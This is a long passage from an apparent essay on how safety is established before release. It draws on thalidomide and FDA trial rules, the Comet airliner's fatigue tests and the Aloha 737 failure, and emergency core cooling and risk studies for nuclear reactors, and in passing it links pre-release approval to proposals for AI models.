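In October 1957, the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide without a prescription as a sedative called Contergan. Barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, killed many people by overdose, but Grünenthal's researchers could not find a dose of thalidomide that killed a mouse. The firm advertised it as outstandingly safe, and doctors came to recommend it for nausea in pregnancy.

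Grünenthal did run animal experiments, and they showed whether a large dose of thalidomide would kill. But the company did not establish what months of daily use would do to nerves, or what the drug would do to an embryo. Its clinical trials consisted largely of giving the drug to doctors and collecting their impressions.

From 1959 doctors reported patients with numbness and pain in their hands and feet, symptoms of nerve damage that was sometimes permanent. The damage to embryos took longer to recognise, although the first known victim was born on Christmas Day 1956, before the drug's launch. She was the daughter of a Grünenthal employee who had brought the drug home. She was born without ears, but nobody connected this to the drug. Over the next few years, German clinics saw more and more babies with hands or feet growing almost directly from the trunk.

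In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician who had been questioning the mothers, told Grünenthal that he suspected Contergan. The company withdrew the drug later that month, after a newspaper reported his suspicion. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, had independently reached the same conclusion and published it in *The Lancet* in December.

*Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) estimates that more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. Many died in infancy, and nobody counted the miscarriages. Thalidomide does this harm only if the mother takes it roughly 20 to 36 days after conception, when many women do not yet know they are pregnant. A trial could therefore have included pregnant women and still missed the danger if they had joined a month later.

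Thalidomide was on sale for four years before the hazard came to light, and even then the discovery was partly luck. Limb defects of this kind were so rare that a handful of cases in one city stood out. If thalidomide had caused a common defect, such as a hole in the heart, doctors might have prescribed it for much longer.

### What Frances Kelsey asked for

In September 1960, the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide. The agency gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined a month earlier. As a student in Chicago in 1937, Kelsey had helped with the animal experiments that confirmed which ingredient of the Elixir was poisonous. She later found that rabbit embryos could not break down quinine as adult rabbits could.

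Kelsey and her colleagues considered the application incomplete. It had little about how the body absorbed and disposed of the drug, the long-term animal studies were weak, and many of the clinical reports read more like testimonials than studies. Each time Kelsey judged the application incomplete, Merrell had to resubmit it, and the 60 days started again. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage, which Merrell had not mentioned to her. She asked for more evidence about the nerve damage, and in May she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, which Merrell did not have. Merrell was still pressing for approval when the news came from Germany, and it withdrew the application in March 1962.

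Kelsey had enough general knowledge of how drugs behave in embryos to ask the right question, and the law allowed her to wait for an answer. She did not predict the limb defects, and nobody could have from what was then known.

The drug reached Americans anyway. Under the investigational exemption, Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, who passed them on to nearly 20,000 patients. Many patients did not know the drug was experimental, and many doctors kept poor records. The FDA later linked thalidomide to 17 malformed children in the United States, some of whose mothers had obtained the tablets abroad. On paper this was one of the largest drug trials of its day, but Merrell had not arranged to find out what happened to the patients, and it learned about the birth defects from Germany.

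### The 1962 amendments and the phases of a trial

Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill, which was mainly about prices, had stalled. The *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962, and Congress passed a revised bill that October. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, with "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies. They also had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug, whereas before they could sell it if the FDA didn't object. Companies had to tell the FDA before testing a drug on people, obtain the patients' consent in most cases, and report harms discovered after approval. People who propose approval of AI models before release often have this system in mind.

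The FDA's regulations of 1963 divided human testing, which follows animal studies, into three phases. The present rules give these sizes:

- Phase 1 usually has 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers. Researchers look for side effects, find tolerable doses and measure how the body handles the drug.
- Phase 2 has up to a few hundred patients with the disease, for a first look at whether the drug works.
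- Phase 3 has several hundred to several thousand patients, and compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

Each phase exposes more people than the last, and begins only after earlier results have given some reason to expect that those people will be safe. Steamboat passengers had no such protection, because a new boiler went straight from the workshop to a full boat.

The 1938 safety rule had kept thalidomide off the American market. The best-known requirement of the 1962 law, proof that a drug works, would not have stopped it, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. The law's controls on experimental use dealt most directly with what Merrell had done.

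### Approval without an explanation

Neither law required a company to explain how its drug worked. The FDA later approved thalidomide itself even though nobody yet knew which molecule in the body it acted on. The approvals, in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, came with strict controls to prevent pregnancy.

In *Identification of a Primary Target of Thalidomide Teratogenicity* (2010), Ito, Ando and colleagues found the main protein through which thalidomide causes birth defects. They attached thalidomide to beads, mixed the beads with the contents of human cells and looked at which proteins stuck. One was cereblon, which helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. To test whether binding to cereblon caused the defects, they gave zebrafish embryos a version that still worked but that thalidomide could not bind to.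 These embryos developed almost normally when exposed to the drug, while ordinary ones had stunted fins.

In 2018 two research groups found that when thalidomide is attached to cereblon, cereblon marks for destruction a protein called SALL4, which embryos need to form limbs. The mouse versions of these proteins differ slightly from the human ones, so mouse embryos keep their SALL4 and grow normal legs. This explains why thalidomide deforms rabbits and monkeys but generally not mice or rats, as researchers had noticed in the 1960s. A careful company that tested pregnant rats in 1956 might well have concluded that the drug was safe. If it had understood the mechanism, it would have known that rats were a poor guide to the drug's effect on human embryos.

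Doctors use other common drugs without a settled explanation of how they work, as they did with thalidomide before 2010. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without agreeing on how it steadies mood, and anaesthetists give millions of people each year gases whose action is still disputed.

### Why a randomised trial can do without theory

Suppose doctors give a new drug to the patients who seem strong enough to take it, and these patients do better than the rest. The drug may have helped them, or they may have been healthier to begin with. A researcher could try to adjust for every difference that affects recovery, but would have to know what those differences were. A randomised trial assigns the drug by chance, so the two groups tend to be alike in everything else, including causes of recovery that nobody has discovered, and any remaining imbalance follows the laws of probability.

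Take a trial with 100 patients in each group, in which 65 recover on the drug and 50 on the placebo. If the drug did nothing, the recovery rate in both groups would be about 57.5 per cent, and the difference between them would vary by chance with a standard error of

√(2 × 0.575 × 0.425 / 100) = 0.070

The observed difference of 0.15 is 2.15 times that. If the drug had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would occur by chance in a little under 2 per cent of such trials, which is below the usual threshold of 2.5 per cent, or 1 in 40. For decades the FDA generally wanted two successful trials, and a useless drug would pass both about once in 1,600 attempts.

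A trial can also disprove a theory that seems sound. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed extra beats. In *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) gave two of these drugs or a placebo to patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, more than double the death rate on the placebo, where 26 of 743 had died.

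Theory still matters in deciding how far to believe a positive result. Suppose 100 drugs each go through one trial, which has an 80 per cent chance of passing a drug that works and a 2.5 per cent chance of passing one that doesn't. If half of the drugs work, about 40 effective drugs and one ineffective drug will pass. If only five work, about four effective drugs and two or three ineffective ones will pass, so more than a third of the successes will be false. The FDA recognised this in revised draft guidance in June 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the agency may sometimes accept a result that misses the 2.5 per cent threshold, but warns that even a result that meets it may not be enough if the drug was unlikely to work.

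### What trials miss

A trial will miss very rare harms and any harm that takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. From the 1940s doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. In 1953 a controlled trial in Chicago, which looked at pregnancies and births, found that DES did not work, but many doctors kept prescribing it. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston studied eight young women with a very rare vaginal cancer. The mothers of seven had taken DES while pregnant with them.

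Trials also provide little evidence about people who are not in them. In 1977, with thalidomide in mind, the FDA advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of early trials, and it did not reverse this until 1993. The policy protected embryos in the trials, but it left doctors with less evidence about how drugs on sale would affect women and pregnancies. Without a representative trial, doctors have to rely on experience with the drug in use or on some understanding of the drug.

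### Peltzman's criticism

The Chicago economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 amendments had done more harm than good. American companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman fitted a model to the earlier years that used the size of the market to predict the number of new drugs, and it predicted that the old pace would continue. He also found few signs that the law had removed useless drugs. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescription drugs.

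This was a quantified version of Wildavsky's complaint about anticipation. Regulators have more reason to fear approving a drug too soon than too late, because newspapers report the victims of a bad drug, while patients who die waiting for a good one do not know that it would have saved them.

Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that many of the lost drugs might have been minor variations on existing ones. FDA officials argued that the number of important new drugs had not fallen. Britain did not require proof of effectiveness in the 1960s, so comparing it with the United States helps separate the law's effect from other causes. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the decade and about threefold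 in Britain. Other causes were therefore responsible for much of the American decline, but the law probably made it considerably worse.

The evidence is weaker for Peltzman's claim that there were few useless drugs to remove. The 1962 law also applied to drugs the FDA had cleared since 1938, and the agency spent two decades reviewing them with the help of the National Academy of Sciences. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed these for years without discovering that they didn't work, because many patients get better anyway. That seems a strong reason to require trials, though it doesn't show how large or how slow they need to be.

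### The plausible mechanism framework, 2025 and 2026

Some diseases have too few patients for any trial. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby known as K.J., whose liver could not clear ammonia from his blood because of mutations in a single gene. They built a gene editor to correct one of his mutations, and the FDA allowed its use for him alone. Two FDA leaders, Prasad and Makary, then proposed a general route for such treatments in *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway* (2025). They used K.J.'s case to illustrate five eligibility conditions (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Outlines Plausible Mechanism Approval Pathway for Personalized Therapies*, 2025).

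The agency turned the proposal into draft guidance in February 2026. According to the FDA's announcement, a developer should identify the abnormality that causes the disease, show that the treatment acts on that cause or close to it, and confirm that it has hit its target in the patient. The developer also needs good records of how the disease progresses in untreated patients, to replace a placebo group. For full approval, patients must improve, or show a change in a measurement that reliably predicts improvement. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* points out that the draft does not create a new kind of approval or relax the legal standard.

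Under the framework, understanding matters most after the first approval. A gene editor has a guide, a short strand of RNA that leads it to one place in the DNA. A developer can change the guide to suit another patient's mutation and leave the rest of the product alone. Under the February draft, a well-supported mechanism could justify adding versions for mutations that nobody in the trial had. Massengill also changed one ingredient of a proven medicine and relied on the medicine's old record. But the gene-editing developer must explain why the record still applies and test the part that changed.

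FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), a second draft issued on 27 October, addresses how to do this. As MichBio's *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing* summarises it, the developer defines in advance which features may vary and by how much. Within those limits, the FDA would treat a new version as a manufacturing change, which laboratory tests and the existing clinical evidence could support without a new trial. The developer would still have to check every new guide for edits in the wrong place, since a guide that is accurate for one sequence may not be accurate for another. The developer would also have to show that success in the laboratory predicts success in the patient.

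Both documents are non-binding drafts. Comments on the October draft closed on 27 November 2026. Patient groups have complained that the February draft is too demanding, because many rare diseases lack good records of untreated patients, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help*.

Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe of the University of Pennsylvania worry more about how widely the idea might be used. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), they support it for treatments that suit one patient or a few, but note that FDA leaders have talked of using it for common diseases too. The agency is already moving towards requiring less trial evidence in general. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) reports that in February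 2026 its leaders signalled that one controlled study with confirmatory evidence would become the default, even for common diseases.

Fernandez Lynch and Joffe have good reason to want a narrow scope. In K.J.'s disease, one broken gene disables one enzyme, and doctors can measure the ammonia that builds up. Common diseases usually have many causes. The heart drugs of the 1980s also had a plausible mechanism, but it took a trial with hundreds of patients in each group to reveal that they were killing people. Common diseases have enough patients for such a trial.

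## The Comet airliner, 1952 to 1954: a fatigue test that gave the wrong answer

The inspectors who tested steamboat boilers after 1852 assumed that a vessel that holds a high pressure will also hold a lower one. A century later, the de Havilland Aircraft Company applied the same idea to the cabin of the Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers. But a vessel that passes such a test can still fail when the lower pressure is applied and released thousands of times. De Havilland eventually tested for this too, but the result was badly wrong because its earlier strength tests had altered the piece of cabin it used.

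The Comet entered service with the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) on 2 May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time. To let passengers breathe, air from the engines kept the cabin at a much higher pressure than the air outside. This pressure difference, which engineers called P, was about 8.25 psi, roughly 50% higher than in other airliners.

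### Metal fatigue and the corners of windows

Metal that can hold a large steady load may break under a much smaller one that is applied and removed many times. In this process, called metal fatigue, a tiny crack forms and grows with each repetition until the remaining metal can no longer carry the load. This may take a few thousand repetitions if the stress is close to the metal's breaking strength, or millions if it is far below. Steel can bear repeated stress indefinitely if the stress is low enough, but aluminium alloys generally cannot.

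An airliner's cabin goes through one cycle on each flight, as it swells slightly on the climb and relaxes on the descent. The formula for a boiler gives a rough idea of the stress. The Comet's cabin was 123 inches across, and the skin around the windows was 0.036 inches thick, so the stress was about

8.25 × 123 / (2 × 0.036) = 14,100 psi

The alloy broke at about 65,000 psi, but the reserve of strength was smaller than it seems because the skin had holes in it. The skin has to carry the tension around each hole, and the tension is highest at the corners, an effect engineers call a stress concentration. A rivet hole near a corner raises the stress again in the metal right beside it.

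### De Havilland's tests

British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓P without permanent deformation and to have a design strength of 2P, where P was the cabin's working pressure. De Havilland went further, designing for 2½P and testing two large sections of cabin to 2P. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the company believed that a cabin undamaged by 2P would not fail from fatigue at P. The Air Registration Board, which set the technical requirements for British airliners, agreed. De Havilland also pressurised the front section 2,000 times to slightly more than P, though it did not intend this as a fatigue test.

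By then fatigue had broken the wings of several transport aircraft, and engineers had begun to worry about cabins. In June 1953 the Board proposed a test of 15,000 cycles at a pressure somewhat above P, to allow for scatter, the variation in fatigue life between structures built to the same drawings. De Havilland took the same front section and applied only P, about 16,000 times. The test ended in September because of a crack that had started from a small defect at the corner of a window. Including the earlier 2,000 cycles, the section had lasted 18,000. The company planned for each Comet to last 10,000 flights, and in July none had made more than about 800.

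Even at face value, the test result was weaker evidence than it looked. Experience suggested that when the stress is high, the strongest of a set of nominally identical structures may last at least nine times as long as the weakest. If the test section was among the strongest, the weakest Comet might last only 2,000 flights. De Havilland did not think the stress was high. It had calculated about 28,000 psi near the window corners, but this was an average over two or three inches of skin. Government engineers later estimated, from measurements on a complete Comet, that the stress at the edge was 43,000 psi.

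### How the overload changed the test section

At 2P, the stress at the edge should have been twice 43,000, or 86,000 psi, well above the breaking strength. Yet the section did not break, because the alloy could stretch, and a small area at the corner stretched permanently. When the testers released the pressure, the surrounding skin returned to its original size and squeezed the corner, which was now slightly too big for its place. From then on, the corner started every cycle in compression, and the cabin pressure had to overcome that compression before it could pull on the metal.

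A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the metal starts to stretch permanently at 50,000 psi and carries no more than that as it stretches. After a test to 2P, the stress left at the corner is 50,000 − 86,000, or −36,000 psi (compression). Applying P then adds 43,000 psi, which brings the stress to only 7,000 psi.

| Highest pressure applied before | Stress left at the corner (psi) | Stress at the corner in normal flight (psi) |
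|---|---|---|
| P (8.25 psi) | 0 | 43,000 |
| 1⅓P (11 psi) | −7,000 | 36,000 |
| 2P (16.5 psi) | −36,000 | 7,000 |

The stress still swings by 43,000 psi on each flight, but fatigue cracks grow mainly while the metal is in tension. The Comets that airlines flew had never been pressurised to 2P, so they got little or none of this protection. The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* calls the process cold-working (permanently deforming metal without heating it) and identifies the reuse of the overloaded fuselage as the significant mistake.

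The court of inquiry considered this only a partial explanation. De Havilland had closed the open end of the front section with a stiff bulkhead fairly near the windows of interest, and this may have changed the stress around them. The section also lacked some of its windows.

Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the inquiry that he had known an earlier overload might lengthen the section's life. He had thought 18,000 cycles left a large enough margin that this effect would not matter, at least for the immediate future. The court accepted this as reasonable given what engineers then knew.

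De Havilland had deliberately relied more on tests than on detailed calculation because it did not trust any method of calculating the highest stress at a corner. After the accidents, Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, made an approximate calculation from existing theory about holes in pressurised cylinders, and it supported the measured figure. A similar estimate before the tests could have warned the company that 2P would stretch the corners, so the section would no longer represent the aircraft it was selling.

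### Calcutta, Elba and Naples

On 2 May 1953, a year to the day after the first passenger service, a Comet broke up in a violent thunderstorm six minutes after leaving Calcutta. All 43 people on board died. An Indian court concluded that either the storm's gusts were too strong for the aircraft or the pilot overcontrolled it while trying to fly through them, and this is still the official cause.

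On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP, known as Yoke Peter, was climbing out of Rome when a radio message from its crew stopped mid-sentence. The aircraft fell into the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. It had made 1,290 pressurised flights.

BOAC suspended its Comet services and set up a committee to consider what might have happened. The members looked into vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faulty controls, wing fatigue, weak window panels and engine fires, and concluded that fire was the most likely cause. Engineers then made many modifications. They put steel plate around the turbines in case a blade broke off, although no blade in that type of engine was known to have failed. They did nothing about fatigue in the cabin, because the test of 18,000 cycles had wrongly convinced de Havilland's designers that it was not a danger.

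The Air Safety Board, which advised the minister responsible for aviation, admitted that nobody had found the cause and that the Calcutta crash might have had the same cause. It still recommended returning the Comets to normal use, and they resumed passenger flights on 23 March. By then the navy had raised Yoke Peter's engines and the centre of its wing from the seabed, but not the front of its fuselage.

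Sixteen days later, on 8 April, a Comet on charter to South African Airways broke up near Naples, at about the same height and the same time after leaving Rome. All 21 people on board died. This aircraft had made only 900 pressurised flights. BOAC stopped flying Comets at once, and the minister withdrew their certificate of airworthiness.

The court blamed nobody for letting the Comets fly again. Britain and other countries normally let a type of aircraft keep flying after one unexplained crash, a practice that was questioned again after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in 2018. The engineers had dealt with every danger they could think of. But they had no evidence that any of their changes had corrected the fault that destroyed Yoke Peter, so they could conclude very little from sixteen days of safe flying.

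### The water tank at Farnborough

The government gave the investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment. Hall's staff noticed how similar the two accidents over the Mediterranean were, and thought the modifications made after Elba had ruled out many explanations other than fatigue. On 18 April Hall decided to test a complete cabin for fatigue.

The engineers put G-ALYU, a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, into a specially built tank. They filled the tank and the cabin with water, then pumped more water into the cabin to raise its pressure. They used water because a cabin full of air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. They also bent the wings up and down to imitate gusts, and about every thousand cycles they raised the pressure to 11 psi.

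In June, after about 1,830 simulated flights, the cabin split open from the corner of an escape hatch window. Algae in the water had stained part of the crack, so that part must have been open for several cycles before the crack suddenly spread. The cabin had lasted about 3,060 flights in total, and the engineers thought this might correspond to 2,500 in ordinary service, where the cabin would also suffer vibration and landing loads. Percy Walker, the head of Farnborough's structures department, was asked at the inquiry what safe life he would have given the Comet based on this failure. According to The Press' *Comet Inquiry* (1954), he replied that he would not have thought it "worth flying at all".

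The result also helped the investigators search the seabed. They built wooden models of the Comet that would break where they suspected the cabin had burst, launched them from a balloon and photographed the falling pieces. The pieces fell as the damage to the wreckage suggested the Comet's had. The team reasoned that a bursting cabin would have thrown some large pieces clear, and that these would lie further back along the route from Rome. In July they moved the search there, and in August an Italian fishing boat brought up part of the cabin roof.

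This piece contained two small windows that covered radio aerials. The skin showed signs of fatigue at a bolt hole near the corner of one of them. Investigators also found paint from the cabin on the wings, in a pattern that could only have formed while the wings were still whole, so the cabin had burst first.

Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not entirely convinced. He thought it improbable that two Comets would fail at around 1,000 flights if the average life was about 3,000. Walker replied that the longest of the three lives was only a little more than three times the shortest, well within the usual ninefold range. Tye could not suggest another cause. The court accepted fatigue as the cause of the Elba crash, but said only that it was possible at Naples, where the water was too deep for salvage.

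### Common errors about the windows

Engineers had been studying metal fatigue for more than a century when the Comets crashed, although popular accounts often blame the crashes on ignorance of it and on square passenger windows. Fatigue was familiar enough to feature in Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway*, which the government's lawyer cited at the opening of the inquiry, according to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*. Engineers knew much less about how to test a pressurised cabin for fatigue.

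According to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, the break at Elba started at an aerial window in the roof and the one in the tank at an escape hatch, so neither of the failures that investigators could trace began at a passenger window. The passenger windows were also not truly square, since their corners had a radius of three inches, according to Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962) in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*.

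Still, the popular story is partly right. Atkinson and his colleagues put another Comet through 11,319 cycles. Nine of its ordinary windows cracked, the first at 5,248 cycles, but none of its aerial windows did. All the cracks began near the corners, at holes for rivets that helped hold a reinforcing frame around each opening, so the reinforcement had created weak points.

This cabin lasted about twice as long as the one at Farnborough, and its cracks grew more slowly. Atkinson and colleagues attributed much of the difference to testing with cabin pressure alone and no wing loads. This suggests that de Havilland's test would have been somewhat optimistic even with a fresh cabin. They found that by the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long, about 90 per cent of the cabin's life had gone, so an airline relying on routine inspections would have had little time to catch it.

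### Fail-safe and damage-tolerant design

In February 1955 the minister told Parliament that the government accepted all of the court's recommendations, and that pressurised aircraft would generally have to undergo tank tests (Hansard, 1955). A year later, new British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not already been through strength tests. The Air Registration Board wanted makers to provide at least two airframes of each new type, one for each kind of test. De Havilland planned thicker skin and stronger, redesigned openings. Its larger Comet 4 began flying across the Atlantic in October 1958.

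The first Comet was designed on a principle called safe life. Its designers estimated how many flights a part could safely make, and the airline was to repair or replace the part before it reached that number. The method depends heavily on an accurate estimate. Boeing and other makers were moving to fail-safe design, in which the structure has more than one path to carry a load and has features that stop or redirect cracks. If one part breaks, the rest should hold long enough for the crew to land.

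Later rules combined the two approaches in damage-tolerant design. Engineers assume that a structure will contain damage and work out how fast it could grow. They then set inspections close enough together for mechanics to find it while the aircraft can still fly safely. They no longer need to predict exactly when a crack will begin, but they still need to understand how cracks grow and where to look for them.

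### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii, leaving passengers strapped in their seats and exposed to the open air. The crew managed to land, but a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out of the plane and killed, and 65 people were injured.

The aircraft had a fail-safe fuselage, with metal straps that divided its skin into panels ten inches square (Downer, 2010, *Anatomy of a Disaster*). A crack that reached a strap was meant to turn, opening a flap of skin that would let the air out gently. Boeing expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade, so it drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin opened as planned. It also put half a fuselage through 150,000 pressure cycles, twice the intended life, without producing a major crack.

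The designers had allowed for a single tear of up to 40 inches, and believed that inspectors would find any fatigue crack long before it grew that long. On the Aloha aircraft, tiny cracks had formed at many neighbouring rivet holes in the same row. They joined almost at once into a tear too long for the straps to control.

The aircraft was 19 years old and had made short flights in warm, salty air throughout its service. The glue between its overlapping sheets of skin had not bonded properly, so salt water had seeped in, corroded the metal and put more load on the rivets. Boeing had tested a new, well-bonded fuselage in a dry laboratory. The test improved on de Havilland's in several ways, but the test fuselage was again stronger than some of the aircraft in service.

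Downer, a sociologist, calls Aloha 243 an epistemic accident, meaning one that happens because an engineering assumption turns out to be false, although people had good reasons to believe it. He argues that these accidents are more likely in novel designs, and that they tend to recur until someone discovers the false assumption, because it is built into every copy. The Comet fits both points. Downer contrasts epistemic accidents with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, in which several minor failures happen to combine in a way that nobody could foresee and that is unlikely to happen twice.

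Downer (2019) argues in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* that testing cannot eliminate such accidents because the conditions that might matter are endless. Testers must use a theory to choose which conditions to include, often the same theory that guided the design. Boeing both designed and tested the fuselage on the belief that cracks would grow singly and slowly.

This is a good argument that some accidents of this kind will always happen, but it does not show that these ones were unavoidable. Harper knew that an overload could lengthen a specimen's life, and de Havilland could have tested a second section. By 1988 the industry had long known that some early 737s had flaws that led to cracking, and the official investigation criticised Aloha's maintenance. In both cases, people knew some of the relevant facts but underestimated how much they mattered.

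Engineers can at least learn from epistemic accidents if investigators can find the cause. Yoke Peter came down in roughly 500 feet of water, and the Comet lost off Naples came down in more than 3,000 feet. Downer argues that if the Aloha aircraft had vanished into the Pacific, other 737s would have failed in the same way.

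## Nuclear reactors and airliners: when service experience can and cannot prove safety

The lessons from the Aloha accident applied to hundreds of other 737s. Reactor makers have never had so many copies of one design to learn from, and in the 1960s American makers enlarged their reactors much faster than they gained experience with them. Between 1963 and 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued construction permits for 38 reactors with an output above 515 megawatts, most of them between 800 and 1,100. Operating experience was limited to reactors of around 200 megawatts or less. Engineers called this "design by extrapolation", according to an official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the AEC in 1975. They had already used this approach on coal plants, and one utility executive complained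 that the huge new plants did not run like the old ones.

### Emergency core cooling

In these reactors, water flows past thousands of thin metal rods filled with uranium. The uranium atoms split and heat the water, which makes steam for a turbine. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds, but the fragments of the atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat, called decay heat. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat. Decay heat at 3 per cent of that would be 90 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if the water is gone.

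In a loss-of-coolant accident, water escapes through a broken pipe or an open valve faster than the plant's ordinary pumps can replace it. The emergency core cooling system must then pump in more. Until the mid-1960s engineers also relied on the thick containment building around the reactor, which they expected to hold even if this system failed. But in 1967 an AEC task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory concluded that the melted core of a large reactor might break out of its containment. Public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling, and nobody had much experience with it.

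### The Idaho tests of 1970 and 1971

The AEC had been planning since the early 1960s to build a small reactor in Idaho, called LOFT (Loss-of-Fluid Test), and drain its coolant. The project fell years behind. According to a history from Idaho National Laboratory, the AEC diverted some of the project's money to a new type of reactor, and suppliers could not deliver the main pump and heat exchangers on time.

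To help design LOFT, researchers ran "semiscale" tests on a simulated core only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated it electrically, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure in the vessel held the coolant back, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break without reaching the core.

The physical model differed from a real reactor in its size, proportions and water channels, so the test was far from representative. But the researchers had used the industry's calculation methods to predict the result, and the prediction was wrong. A test that does not match real use can still discredit a calculation method if the method should have covered the test.

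The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that supervised it. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria for emergency cooling, which forced some plants to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, attacked the criteria as vague, and the AEC agreed to public hearings.

### The hearings and the 1974 rule

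The hearings began in January 1972 and filled 135 days over a year and a half. Ford and Kendall (1974), who took part as critics, list the other participants as the AEC's staff, the four American reactor makers, a group of utilities and sixty citizens' groups. Daniel Ford testified that he had expected opposition from scientists at the AEC's own laboratories and had been astonished by how many shared his doubts (*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*). The critics also had reason to question the source of the evidence, because the AEC had paid Westinghouse and General Electric to test the emergency cooling of reactors they had designed themselves (Leyse 2018, *NRC Cherry-Picking in the Post-Fukushima Era*).

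The AEC published its final rule in January 1974. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* still contains its main limits. They apply to the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, which reacts with steam when it is very hot, becomes brittle and gives off hydrogen. In a calculated accident:

- the cladding must not get hotter than 2,200 °F (1,204 °C)
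- oxidation must not consume more than 17 per cent of its thickness at any point
- the reaction must not produce more than 1 per cent of the hydrogen that would come from all the cladding around the fuel
- the core must keep a shape that water can cool, and the system must go on cooling it for as long as necessary

*Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis* (March 2026) explains that the first two limits were stand-ins for the fourth, since brittle cladding can shatter and block the flow of water.

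Owners use a computer model to show that they meet the limits. They must calculate the effects of breaks of many sizes, up to the complete severing of the largest pipe. They must also compare the model with experiments and allow for its uncertainty. If they find an error that changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F, they have 30 days to report it. The rule depends on understanding because nobody will test a working power station by severing its main pipe.

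LOFT finally ran its first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel in December 1978. The cladding reached about 960 °F, well below both the legal limit and the predictions. Water returned to the core sooner than the models had predicted, so their error was on the safe side. In later tests the cladding got hotter, but the emergency cooling still worked. These results were much better evidence than those from the semiscale tests. But LOFT produced only about 50 megawatts of heat and its core was less than half as tall as a commercial one, so engineers still needed a model to apply the results to a full-sized plant.

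### The Reactor Safety Study

Even a perfect cooling model would not show how often the pumps would fail to start. In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of how likely a serious accident was. Earlier attempts to estimate this had gone badly. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a booklet on the history of the study, describes a contractor in the 1960s whose estimates were as low as one catastrophic accident in 10¹⁶ years of operation, which is about 700,000 times the age of the universe.

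Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. The team could then combine failure rates for ordinary parts into a probability for an accident that had never happened. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, the two failures together will melt a core about once in 100,000 years.

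The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) added up the probabilities of all the accident sequences its team had found and put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The team expected most melts to cause little harm outside the plant. With 100 reactors, it considered an accident that killed 1,000 people about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed as many. The team conceded in the summary that there was "no way of proving" that it had considered every sequence, but thought it unlikely that it had missed an important one.

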